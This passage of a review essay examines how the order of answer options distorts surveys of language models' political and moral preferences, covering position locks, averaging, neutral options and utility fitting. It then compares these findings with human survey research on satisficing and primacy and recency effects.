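The study also tried ten wordings of the opening question, such as asking for the model's "view" or its "perspective". Changing the wording could move a model further on the compass than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020, yet both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings. These results are good evidence against trusting the exact coordinates, but they don't show that the models had no political lean. Röttger and colleagues appropriately recommended "local" claims about particular settings over "global" ones about a model's values.

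### Is anything left after randomization?

The artifact view combines two claims. The stronger is that answers no longer depend on a question's content once researchers randomize the format. The weaker is that a result from a single format can't be trusted. Most of the evidence so far supports the weaker claim, and the stronger one rests mainly on the near-uniform answers to census questions.

We can learn little about values from those answers. "What is this person's sex?" has no correct answer when the prompt doesn't describe a person, so 50/50 is a sensible reply. "No" would be a much better guess on the birth question, but a model that guesses badly about demographics could still consistently oppose torture. The follow-up with opinion polls addresses part of this objection, but it mainly showed that models appear closest to evenly divided groups, and so would a model with mild but real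 leanings.

Averaging can also hide a preference, as the flip-pair calculation showed. In the birth example it hides very little, since the log-odds estimate is only about four points from 50%. But the smallest models gave the same letter nearly every time, so their averages would be close to 50% whether or not they had a weak preference.

Even in the original study, the pattern was less clear in tuned models. Their averaged answers varied much more from question to question than those of base models. These answers were still closer to uniform than to the census, and GPT-4, the best match to the human populations, was closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions. But in the largest models, tuning brought the answers closer to the census. A model's answers can also differ from those of the American population and still depend on the question.

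Later studies show that models' raw survey answers are not always evenly spread. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) contrasts the high variation in the census study with work by Bisbee and colleagues, whose simulated respondents varied less than people do. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), most models either showed no variation on one measure or got the human pattern backwards. These results don't refute the census study, because a position lock could also produce identical answers.

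The best recent support for the artifact view comes from Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*. They gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and told each model to answer as one of five described people. They then varied the wording of the description, the instructions, the wording of the item, and the option symbols, none of which should matter. Crossing all of these gave 3,125 prompts per item.

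On the main questionnaire, two prompts with the same meaning typically gave answers half a step to a full step apart on a five-point scale. In most models, changing the instructions and symbols moved the answers more than rewording the description or the item did. On many items, the four irrelevant factors together explained more of the variation than the choice of person did.

This analysis compares four sources of variation with one, and the result depends on how different the five described people are. One is a 28-year-old who likes street photography and yoga, which gives a model little basis for rating how talkative she is. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they did not test reversed options or large commercial models. They also found that the described person had more influence in larger models, though some items remained mostly artifact even at 14 billion parameters.

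To test the strong claim directly, a study has to cancel the format effects and then check whether the answers still depend on content. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues did this in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), using the Political Compass Test and eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They crossed answer order with label order, so that a model answering only by position or label would average out at the centre of the compass. In the standard order alone, a model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 4.36 on a social scale from −10 to 10 and look authoritarian.

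After this correction, a model that ignores the propositions looks like a centrist. Debevc and colleagues therefore measured the share of a model's individual answers that pointed in the libertarian-left direction reported by earlier studies. A model that ignored the content would have a share of 0.50.

| Model | Economic items | Social items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 | 0.57 |
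| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The strong claim fits the smallest model but not the larger ones. Their remaining lean is moderate, and about three in ten answers from the largest Gemma model go the other way. Position and label biases can't explain this lean, but it is only a tendency to respond to content in a consistent direction, which is less than a political belief.

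Two studies of prompt wording also count against the strong claim, although neither isolates the order of the options. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that different prompts mainly changed how strongly models expressed a value, and generally did not change whether the value was encouraged or discouraged. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% across five versions of the prompt, compared with 2.5% or less for tasks in which models chose actions in a scenario. Questionnaires may just be more sensitive to prompt wording than choices are as a measure of values. Later work has also found some rankings that hold when the options are reordered.

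### What a single format can get wrong

The weaker claim has held up much better. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinionated text and measured how their agreement with statements changed. In most cases, reversing the answer options reversed the direction of the change, so whether the training appeared to strengthen or weaken a view depended on the order of the options. The training used numbered options, so the models may have learned which number to give rather than which view to favour.

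*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that extra training shifted models' scores significantly, but that the effect of political text did not differ significantly from that of text without political content. A change in score after training is therefore weak evidence that a model has absorbed the politics of its training data.

Some newer models are steadier, but it is hard to tell which without testing them. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order and label effects on moral and arithmetic questions, with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini as the main exception. That model leaned towards the first-listed answer by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view in an open format, but towards the last-listed answer by 23.3 points in yes/no questions. Applying one format's correction to the other would increase the error.

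Testing several formats doesn't always yield a usable answer. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) ran a moral questionnaire with its rating scale in both directions and averaged the results, because the researchers could not tell which version was closer to the model's actual profile. Suppose a model rates the importance of fairness 5 out of 6 on one version and 2 on the other. The average of 3.5 no longer depends on the direction of the scale, but it could come from a model with a moderate view of fairness, a strong view hidden by the format, or no view at all.

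## The view that order effects express indifference

On a two-option question, an average of 50% is as ambiguous as the 3.5 on the fairness scale. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model which answers "A" in both orders is indifferent, and that "A" is what it returns when the prompt forces a choice. If so, order effects identify the pairs of options that the model values about equally, and they don't undermine claims about its values.

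### From forced choices to utilities

The argument comes from a study of 23 models and 500 outcomes, which are short descriptions of possible states of the world. For most experiments, the researchers sent each prompt ten times in each order at a temperature of 1. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to pick the most informative pairs.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of an outcome as something that varies from one query to the next. Each outcome x has a utility drawn from a bell curve with mean μₓ and variance σₓ², and the predicted probability of a choice is

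P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean utility of 1.0, y has 0.5, and both have a variance of 0.5, then x should win 69% of the time. If the means are equal, the prediction is 50%.

The fitted utilities predicted choices on pairs not used in the fitting, and the fit was better for larger models. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems that become more coherent with scale.

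Pooling the two orders affects that conclusion because the study treats confident preferences between outcomes as one sign of coherence. Mazeika and colleagues say that order effects become rare in larger models because those models are more confident. But averaging the two orders makes a position-biased model look less confident, so measured confidence would also rise if larger models had the same preferences but less bias toward a particular answer letter.

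### A car or $3,000

Mazeika and colleagues defend their treatment of order effects in an appendix, with GPT-4o as the main example. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders, choosing whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. The model was clearly responding to the options, and its choice depended on order only at the middle amount, where indifference is most plausible.

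The appendix also shows five randomly chosen low-confidence pairs for each of two models. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" on these pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Each model mostly favoured the same letter from pair to pair, as we would expect if it had one default letter for ties.

The main statistical evidence is a comparison of utility models fitted with and without averaging over the two orders. The utility models fitted with averaging predicted held-out choices markedly better across a wide range of language models. Mazeika and colleagues call this "strong evidence" that order effects are a learned way to indicate neutrality.

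The Thurstonian model has no order term, so it treats every order effect as error, and averaging removes much of that error whatever caused it. A language model with a fixed bias towards the first option would also become easier to predict, so the improvement is only weak evidence that order effects express indifference. The appendix also doesn't test whether training taught models to use a letter to express indifference, so "learned" is a guess.

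A fixed order effect can also reproduce the car example. Suppose a model has the same order term for every pair, as Cai and colleagues assume, and no special rule for ties. Its preference for the money, in log-odds, is 5 × ln(amount / $3,000), and the order term is 3. The table shows how often this model would take the money.

| Money offered | Money comes first | Money comes second | Average | With no pull |
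|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 8% | under 1% | 4% | under 1% |
| $2,500 | 89% | 2% | 45% | 29% |
| $3,000 | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| $4,000 | 99% | 17% | 58% | 81% |
| $10,000 | over 99% | 95% | 98% | over 99% |

The model takes the car at $1,000 and the money at $10,000, and usually answers "A" at $3,000, as GPT-4o did. But it also usually answers "A" at $4,000, where it prefers the money. Averaging shrinks that preference from 81% to 58%, and a researcher who scored this tendency to answer "A" as a tie would miss the preference.

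In the car example, answering "A" in both orders could mean that the options are tied, or that the difference between them is too small to overcome the pull toward "A".

### Evidence from near ties

If order effects express indifference, they should be strongest when two options are close in value. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested the extreme case, where neither option is better. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. In 170 of the menus, options A and B were the same portfolio.

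Most of the models did not split their choices evenly. On average, GPT-4o chose the same letter in 99.5% of its answers on a menu, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were even more lopsided. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at about 58% to 42%. Yet all 12 models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over an inferior one, at least after Buchanan and Foster averaged out position effects.

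This is good evidence that indifference produces a lock in many models. Mazeika and colleagues also need to show that a lock indicates indifference, which they can't test with identical portfolios.

The results give some evidence against the fixed-pull account. Buchanan and Foster's equations assume that the position effect is the same size in every menu. For Qwen 3 14B, the bias on identical portfolios is about 7.6 in log-odds, while an extra percentage point of expected return adds only 0.63. A constant pull that strong would cancel about 12 points of extra return and decide many choices between plainly different portfolios. But Buchanan and Foster report that models show the bias only when the portfolios are identical. If that is right, the pull weakens as the options become less alike, which fits indifference better.

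However, they also describe the results in a way that fits a fixed pull. They write that moving an option can change how strongly a model prefers it, but that this change is observable only when the model is nearly indifferent between the options.

A second study found the same pattern in a task with no answer letters. In *When Specifications Conflict*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models two incompatible definitions of a mathematical function and asked for a value on which the definitions disagreed. One might be a formula and the other a plain-language description or a set of worked examples. The number a model returned showed which definition it had followed. The researchers tested six pairings of four styles, and swapped both the order of the definitions and the function each style described.

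In five of the six pairings, models followed the second definition between 51.3% and 54.5% of the time. In the sixth, which compared bare formulas with formulas embedded in ordinary sentences, they followed the second definition 67.9% of the time. This pairing also had the closest overall result, with the bare formula winning 59.7% of the time.

A fixed pull would also have its largest effect on a close contest, so the size of the difference matters. The two figures for the sixth pairing imply a pull of about 0.8 in log-odds. The same pull would make models follow the second definition about 62% of the time when plain descriptions were paired with examples, a contest the descriptions won 77.8% of the time. The actual rate was no higher than 54.5%. This again suggests that the pull grows near ties. The comparison is rough, because the models disagreed sharply about examples, following them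 between 3% and 56% of the time in that pairing, and a pull has little effect on a model that strongly favours either side.

Closeness in value can't explain every order effect. When Wang and colleagues set logical formulas against truth tables, models preferred the formulas 88% of the time overall, but two Llama models chose whichever came second in 70% and 67% of cases. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) asked models to pick out their own answers from a set. For the three models whose results they plotted, position bias grew with the combined length of the answers. Longer answers may be harder to tell apart without being closer in value.

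### Offering a neutral answer

The obvious way to test whether a model is indifferent is to offer it a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues took the 11 countries from that analysis and asked GPT-4o to compare every pair in both directions. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the midpoint in 100% of comparisons, so every country scored 0.50.

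This shows that the ranking of countries depended on withholding a neutral answer, but it doesn't show that the forced choices were arbitrary. Khan and colleagues averaged over both directions, so if GPT-4o had broken ties by repeating one answer, the four-point scores would have been similar across countries too, but they were uneven. GPT-4o may have had weak preferences that it didn't express when it could answer neutrally, or it may have learned to give "no preference" as the socially acceptable answer to a question about whose life is worth more. The forced ranking might also reflect some irrelevant association with the country names.

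Khan and colleagues also used a different scoring method. They averaged ratings on a scale, whereas Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to choices about different numbers of lives and derived exchange rates from those curves. A direct test would keep the original outcomes and scoring and change only whether the prompt offers a third option.

Models often choose neutral answers in other settings too. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The models gave one of these two answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A forced-choice format would have recorded each of those answers as a choice of one value over the other.

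Answering "depends" is different from being indifferent. Someone who puts truthfulness first in a courtroom and privacy first in a clinic has strong preferences in both places, and would be right to refuse a general ranking. When Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of their rankings, models' stated preferences much better matched their forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. This supports the idea that forced questions mix strong preferences with weak or unsettled ones, but it doesn't show which unsettled ones are ties.

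How often a model uses a neutral option depends on the task. Wang and colleagues added an "uncertain" answer to their conflicting definitions, and DeepSeek-V4 chose it in only about 6% of trials and GPT-5-nano in about 17%. The neutral option's position can also affect whether a model chooses it. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), a model answering a social-bias test chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95% when it came later. These averages differed little, but on 7.8% of items the position of the options determined whether the model took a side.

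A model can also report neutrality accurately and still make patterned choices. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models play users with a stated attitude to risk and, in one condition, no preference about colour. The models correctly reported having no colour preference. But when the researchers changed only the user's attitude to risk, the choice between, say, an orange and a grey phone case shifted noticeably in many scenarios. Across five open models and two pairs of traits, such shifts occurred in 38% to 76% of scenarios.

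The users were invented, so the result is weak evidence about the models' own preferences. But it shows why the same model can give a neutral answer and an uneven set of forced choices. Ren and colleagues also point out that neutrality doesn't require a 50/50 split. A person who doesn't care about colour may take the orange case every time because it is nearer.

### A lock that looks like balance

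Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, attack the averaging step itself. They wrote 18 dilemmas with no right answer, such as fairness against the greatest total benefit, and put them to nine models in Korean. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 in each order. They summarised how firmly a model took sides with an index called extremity:

extremity = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

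where P is the share of answers that favour one designated side, pooled over both orders. An extremity of 1 means the model always picked the same side of each dilemma, and 0 means that every dilemma came out at 50%.

On the fairness dilemma, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in each option order. Pooling the two orders gives P = 0.50 and an extremity of 0, the same result as if the model had weighed the two sides and found them equal. Won and colleagues compare this to a student who ticks the first box on every question without reading it. An examiner who reverses the options on half the papers will record the student as perfectly balanced.

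Refusals can also produce a 50% result. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeats the utility method to study whether stated preferences guide behaviour, counts a reply that names neither option as half a vote for each. This is a reasonable way to avoid discarding data, but a tie, a lock and a refusal can then all enter the utility model as 50%.

Won and colleagues detected locks by checking whether the most common letter was the same in both orders. The table shows the results when they accessed each model through the software its provider's customers typically use.

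| Model | Locked dilemmas out of 18 | 1 − locked fraction | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Sonnet 5 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Fable 5 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Grok-3 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The correlation between the locked fraction and extremity is −0.986, but much of it follows from how the measures are defined. A fully locked dilemma has P = 0.5 and adds nothing to extremity. If 11 of 18 dilemmas are locked, only the other seven can raise the average, so extremity can't go much above 7/18, or 0.39. The third column gives this approximate ceiling. DeepSeek's model is slightly above it because some dilemmas are only partially locked. Won and colleagues therefore treat the correlation as a description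 of the index, not a discovery about models.

A model's answers on the unlocked dilemmas, where its majority letter changed with the order, are more informative. Neither Sonnet nor Opus looks especially noncommittal on these. Sonnet's extremity is 0.87 on its nine unlocked dilemmas, compared with a middling 0.48 overall, and Opus's is 0.62 on its seven.

Fair coin tosses would sometimes produce a lock, where the same letter has the majority in both orders. With 20 tosses per order, "A" and "B" each have a majority with probability 0.412, and the rest are ties. The chance of a lock is therefore 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, or about six dilemmas out of 18. DeepSeek's 18 locks and Opus's 11 are above this chance level. Sonnet's nine are not clearly above it, so Won and colleagues leave Sonnet's status open.

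They recommend five steps for anyone who reports an index of this kind:

1. Ask every item in both orders.
2. For each item, record whether the majority letter stays the same.
3. Report the locked fraction next to the index.
4. Don't interpret a low index until the locked fraction, with its margin of error, has been compared with the chance floor.
5. If a substantial fraction is locked, report the index separately for the remaining items.

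The check would have caught the Opus result. Its weakness is the majority rule, which treats 11 "B" answers out of 20 in each order the same as 20 out of 20. The letter counts are far more informative, because a fair coin would give 40 identical letters only about once in 550 billion attempts.

### What happened when the lock was released

Mazeika and colleagues could accept all this and reply that the locks express indifference, so 0.5 is the right score for them. Won and colleagues' best evidence against that reply comes from asking the same models again under different conditions.

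They first ran Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's subscription command-line tool, where 61% of the dilemmas were locked. The share fell to 39% when they sent the same prompts directly through the company's API, and to 22% with reasoning enabled, which lets the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Extremity was 0.34, 0.66 and 0.64 in the three setups. For DeepSeek's model, the share of locked dilemmas fell from 100% to 22% when it could reason, and extremity rose from 0.06 to 0.63.

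If a lock meant a stable tie, changing the software around the model should not have made it favor one option. So a low score from one setup isn't evidence that the model is neutral in general. But the second set of answers doesn't prove that a preference was there all along, because reasoning could produce a preference that the model doesn't have when it answers at once. Won and colleagues avoid calling the later readings the models' true values.

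It is also unclear how much of the change in Opus came from reasoning. Nearly all of the rise in extremity happened between the command-line tool and the direct connection, with reasoning off in both. With reasoning enabled at maximum effort, Opus reasoned on only 127 of 720 draws, and never on nine of the 18 dilemmas. A later model, Opus 5, rarely locked on the English versions at any effort setting, including two settings where it did no reasoning.

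The instructions that surround the question may matter more. Opus refused to pick a letter on 10.3% of draws through the direct connection, but never through the command-line tool. Some of these refusals came because a single letter would distort a judgment that depended on the situation. When Won and colleagues added typical AI-agent instructions to the direct connection, the refusals disappeared. A forced letter can therefore replace "it depends", which is an objection to the question rather than a report that the options have equal value.

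An early version of their own software made the opposite mistake. It searched each reply for any "A" or "B", found those letters in Haiku's refusals, and recorded a position lock on a dilemma that Haiku had mostly declined to answer.

### Separating indifference from its rivals

A lock has at least three possible causes. The model may be indifferent, it may have a mild preference that a pull overrides, or it may be producing a letter without using the content of the options. Four kinds of test can help distinguish these causes, and some are more useful than others.

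Changing the stakes in small steps is the most informative test. A model that ignores content will stay locked at every amount. GPT-4o did not in the car example, which rules out that explanation. To separate indifference from a fixed pull, researchers need more amounts between $1,000 and $10,000 and the token probabilities at each one. The flip-pair calculation then gives a preference with the pull removed. In the imaginary model above, that preference rises from −0.9 at $2,500 to 1.4 at $4,000, although the usual answer is "A" throughout. In a model that treats those amounts as equivalent to a car, the preference would stay near zero. Counts can't distinguish these two models if every draw returns "A".

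Sampling a model's answers repeatedly in each order can distinguish a model that always picks the same position from one that picks at random. It can't establish why a model always picks the same position, because an indifferent model could behave in either way.

A neutral option helps if researchers compare the results item by item. If order effects express indifference, a model should choose "no preference" on the pairs where it locks and take a side on the others. GPT-4o chose the midpoint for every pair of countries, so Khan and colleagues' data can't reveal this pattern. Offering "equal" and "it depends" as separate answers, and varying their positions in the list, would also help.

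Switching reasoning on is the hardest test to interpret, for the reasons already given. A lock that persists with reasoning on is somewhat better evidence of indifference, but if the lock disappears, that shows only that the first result doesn't generalise.

Ties probably cause many of the order effects in capable models. The results for identical portfolios are hard to explain otherwise, and order seems to matter less as the options differ more. But this doesn't justify scoring every lock as a tie. DeepSeek's model locked on 18 dilemmas, and it took a side on most of them after reasoning. A 50–50 label is safe only where other evidence, such as the model's response to a change in the stakes, shows that it was using the content of the question.

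### Which disagreements between models survive

Locks also distort comparisons between models. If one model is locked at 0.50 and another favours mercy over consistency 90% of the time, the gap of 0.40 looks like a difference in values, though the first model may not have been responding to the dilemma. Won and colleagues therefore counted only cases where two models fell on opposite sides of 0.5, each by more than 0.1, a condition that a fully locked model can't meet.

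Many disagreements between different companies' models passed the test. xAI's Grok-3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the 18 dilemmas, Grok-3 and Haiku on eight, and Fable 5 and Gemini on nine. Dilemmas on which the models took opposite sides accounted for 73% to 88% of the total distance between Grok-3 and each of five other models. These estimates have wide margins of error because there were so few dilemmas, and the interval for Grok-3 and Fable 5 runs from 38% to 92%. Raising the required margin from 0.1 to 0.16 cut the number of disagreements across all 36 pairs of models from 136 to 113.

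The differences among Anthropic's models were less reliable. Opus and Sonnet appeared to disagree on seven dilemmas, but only two of those disagreements passed the check. For Opus and Haiku, five of eight passed.

Even the disagreements that passed may not hold under other conditions. When Won and colleagues translated the dilemmas into English, GPT-5.5 changed sides on five and Grok-3 on three, so some of the ten disagreements between those two models may depend on the Korean wording.

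## Satisficing theory and the evidence from human surveys

Indifference is one reason an answer might change when the options swap places. Survey researchers also attribute such changes in people's answers to satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer. A respondent who satisfices could have a clear preference and still not report it, because they never properly considered the option they would have liked best.

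### Settling for an acceptable answer

The idea of satisficing comes from economics. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, described the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has a stable ranking of outcomes and can calculate which action leads to the best one he can reach. Simon doubted that people really decide this way. In 1956 he used the word "satisficing" for a less demanding procedure, choosing the first option found that meets some standard. For example, a satisficer looking for a flat takes the first that is dry and affordable instead of viewing every flat on the market.

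Krosnick and Alwin applied the idea of satisficing to survey lists. Poll respondents can easily satisfice because they lose almost nothing by giving an acceptable answer instead of the best one. Someone reading a printed list is likely to start at the top, so stopping early favours the first options.

Satisficing theory predicts stronger primacy in longer lists. If each option has an even chance of being good enough, and a respondent takes the first one that is, they reach the second option on a list of two half the time, but the last option on a list of 13 only about once in 4,000 attempts. Real respondents are far more careful, but the same reasoning applies. Krosnick and Alwin also expected stronger primacy when several options seem about equally suitable.

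Satisficing theory predicts primacy on paper but recency in telephone polls, both because respondents readily settle for an acceptable answer. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts thought about the one before. Respondents have time to think only after the interviewer stops, when the last option is the one on their mind. People also tend to look for reasons in favour of whatever they are considering, so they often find the last option acceptable and settle for it.

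*Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (Krosnick, 1991) presents a broad theory of careless answering, called satisficing. In weak satisficing, respondents search their memory and form a judgment, but incompletely or with bias. This produces order effects and acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement. In strong satisficing, respondents skip those steps. They may give every item in a set the same rating, say "don't know", or choose at random.

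Krosnick also specified when satisficing should occur. Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, a review of 141 articles, give the relationship as

p(satisficing) = a₁ × difficulty / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

where the a's are weights. Nothing in the formula keeps the result below 1, so it is better to treat it as shorthand than as an equation to fit to data. The important part is the division. Set the weights to 1 and let a question's difficulty rise from 2 to 4. For a respondent whose ability times motivation is 20, the result goes from 0.1 to 0.2. For one at 5, it goes from 0.4 to 0.8. Hard questions should therefore produce much larger effects in people who are less able or less motivated, which is a more specific prediction than "hard questions are worse".

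### The 1984 experiment on child qualities

Krosnick and Alwin tested the theory on a question about values, using the card of 13 child qualities from the 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Respondents picked the three most desirable qualities and the single most desirable, then the three least important and the single least important. Krosnick and Alwin dropped people with incomplete answers, which left 905 who had seen the qualities in the standard order and 446 who had seen them in reverse.

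The table gives the share of respondents who put a quality among their top three, for the qualities at either end of the card.

| Quality | Place in standard order | Standard order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Tries hard to succeed | 2 | 19.1% | 14.6% |
| Is honest | 3 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Is considerate of others | 11 | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is interested in how and why things happen | 12 | 17.9% | 24.9% |
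| Is a good student | 13 | 6.5% | 16.4% |

All six qualities were chosen more often when they appeared near the top of the card, by an average of 11.6 percentage points. Reversing the order moved good manners from fifth place to eleventh and being a good student from twelfth to seventh. A researcher using the standard card could have reported that Americans value manners slightly more than consideration for others, while one using the reversed card would have found consideration chosen almost four times as often as manners.

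Order had almost no effect on the qualities people called least important. Krosnick and Alwin suggest that respondents knew the list better by then and had three fewer qualities to choose from. That is plausible, but ten qualities is still a long list, and satisficing theory could easily have explained a primacy effect there too.

Primacy alone is weak evidence for satisficing because other theories also predict it. Krosnick and Alwin therefore checked whether primacy was stronger among people for whom careful answering should take more effort. They compared respondents who had at most a high school education and scored six or less on a ten-word vocabulary test with respondents who had some college education and scored seven or more. Order had a significant effect on all six qualities in the table in the first group, but on only one in the second.

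The results favour satisficing, but not overwhelmingly. Counting significant results exaggerates the contrast between the education groups, and Krosnick and Alwin acknowledge that sample sizes explain part of it. The order effects were substantially larger in the less educated group for only four of the six qualities. When they tested directly whether the order effect varied with education, they found reliable differences for some qualities, but not for manners or honesty, which had the largest order effects overall.

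### A flaw in the random assignment

The experiment was also not perfectly randomized. In a footnote, Krosnick and Alwin admit that respondents who saw the standard card were better educated than those who saw the reversed one.

Smith and Peterson (1986), in *Problems in Form Randomization on the General Social Surveys*, found a fault in the survey's procedures. The organisers handed out three forms of the 1984 questionnaire in a repeating cycle, and used another repeating cycle to choose which adult in each household to interview. In households with three eligible adults, the two cycles coincided, so the oldest always got one form and the youngest another. This affected about 10% of respondents in years with three forms. The fault may not have caused the education gap, since adults who live together tend to have similar schooling, and some of the imbalance could be due to chance.

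Krosnick and Alwin argue that the imbalance probably hid part of the order effect. This makes sense for good manners, because better-educated Americans tend to care less about manners in children. Having more of them in the standard group would have lowered the figure for manners on the card where manners came first. The argument works less well for being a good student. That quality is slightly associated with valuing conformity, as manners are, but it came last on the standard card, so the same imbalance would have exaggerated its order effect a little.

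The distortion was probably small either way. When Smith and Peterson reweighted the data for items that appeared on only one form in three-form years, the percentages changed by an average of 0.8 points, whereas the figure for good manners differed by 16.3 points between the two cards.

### What happened to the underlying value

Parents who want children to obey also tend to want them to have good manners, and parents who value curiosity tend to value good judgment. Earlier researchers had summarised these patterns as a single dimension that runs from conformity to self-direction. Krosnick and Alwin asked whether this dimension depended on the order in which the qualities were listed on the card.

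They scored each quality from 1, for the least important of all, to 5, for the most desirable of all. They then used factor analysis, a method that looks for a common cause behind correlated answers. In simplified form, it treats each score as

score = loading × position on the dimension + everything else

Each person has one position on the dimension for all 13 qualities. A quality's loading measures how strongly, and in which direction, it reflects the dimension. Obedience (0.81) and good manners (0.50) loaded towards conformity, while good judgment (−0.58) and curiosity (−0.50) loaded towards self-direction.

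Neither the loadings nor the spread of people along the dimension differed significantly between the two cards. Order mainly changed the "everything else" term, which tended to vary more when a quality was near the top of the card. Krosnick and Alwin attribute this to less sophisticated respondents favoring early qualities whether or not they valued conformity. This changed how many people chose manners, but those who did were still more likely to be on the conformity side of the dimension.

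The assumption of form-resistant correlations is that a question's form changes percentages but not the relationships between variables. The 1984 data support only a modest version of it. The raw variances and covariances of the 13 scores differed between the cards, and the link with income may have differed too. Richer people leaned towards self-direction on both cards, but the correlation was −0.27 with the standard order and −0.46 with the reversed one, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Krosnick and Alwin could not explain it. For education, the correlations were −0.54 and −0.65, a difference well within the range of chance.

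Studies of rating scales have found similar results. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* summarises ten studies that varied the direction of agree–disagree and similar scales. Average answers differed by 0.04 to 0.18 standard deviations in all but one study, and the factor structure was highly similar in both directions, again with one exception. But reversing an ordered scale is a milder change than reversing a list of 13 unrelated qualities, because people can guess the rest of a scale after reading one end.

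Researchers therefore need to account for the order of items on the card when estimating how many Americans prize good manners, but the order is less of a concern when they want to know who leans towards conformity.

### Telephone polls and Supreme Court cases

The largest test of the theory's prediction for spoken questions is Holbrook and colleagues' analysis of 548 experiments from 149 Gallup telephone surveys conducted between 1995 and 2000. All the questions had two options. The researchers measured each order effect as the percentage of respondents who chose an option when they heard it last, minus the percentage who chose it when they heard it first.

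The average effect was 2.19 points toward recency, so an option with 50% support would get about 51% when listed last and 49% when listed first. Of the individual experiments, 19.2% found significant recency and 1.8% found significant primacy. The rest found no significant effect, but the average sample was only 853 people, too few to reliably detect a gap much smaller than seven points. The lopsided split between recency and primacy is better evidence than the number of significant results.

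The average order effect was 2.9 points for people who had not finished high school, 2.6 for those who had, and 0.6 for those with at least some college education. Harder questions increased the effect much more for less educated people. From the bottom to the top of the study's difficulty index, the predicted effect rose by 28 points in the least educated group, 21 in the middle group and 1 in the most educated. Few real questions are likely to fall at either extreme, so the differences between the groups matter more than the exact size of each increase. Krosnick's formula implies this pattern, and Holbrook and colleagues describe it as the first support for that part of the theory.

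They also found some evidence of fatigue. Each earlier question in the interview added about 0.03 points to the order effect, or a little over two points by the end of the longest interviews. This relationship was absent in the 285 experiments that came after 20 questions or fewer.

In *Asking about Complex Policies*, Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2025) tested the theory on questions that should be demanding for almost everyone. Over three years, they asked 6,291 people about 40 issues before the US Supreme Court, with the response options in random order. Respondents favoured the options at the top of the list by an average of 2.8 points. The predicted effect was 17.4 points among people who knew little about the subject and got a long question.

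That interaction fits the theory well, but two other results don't. Neither respondents' education nor the complexity of the question affected the size of the order effect. Jessee and colleagues advise researchers to keep questions brief, even if that means using harder words.

The conflict with the Gallup results may be smaller than it looks. Holbrook and colleagues built their difficulty index from the number of sentences, the words per sentence and the letters per word, so a long question counts as difficult almost by definition. Question length could explain both findings. The disagreement about education is harder to dismiss, because education was the main evidence for satisficing in 1984. Knowledge of the Court may be a better measure of someone's ability to answer questions about it. But the prediction is easy to confirm if researchers can choose the measure of ability after seeing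 which one supports it.

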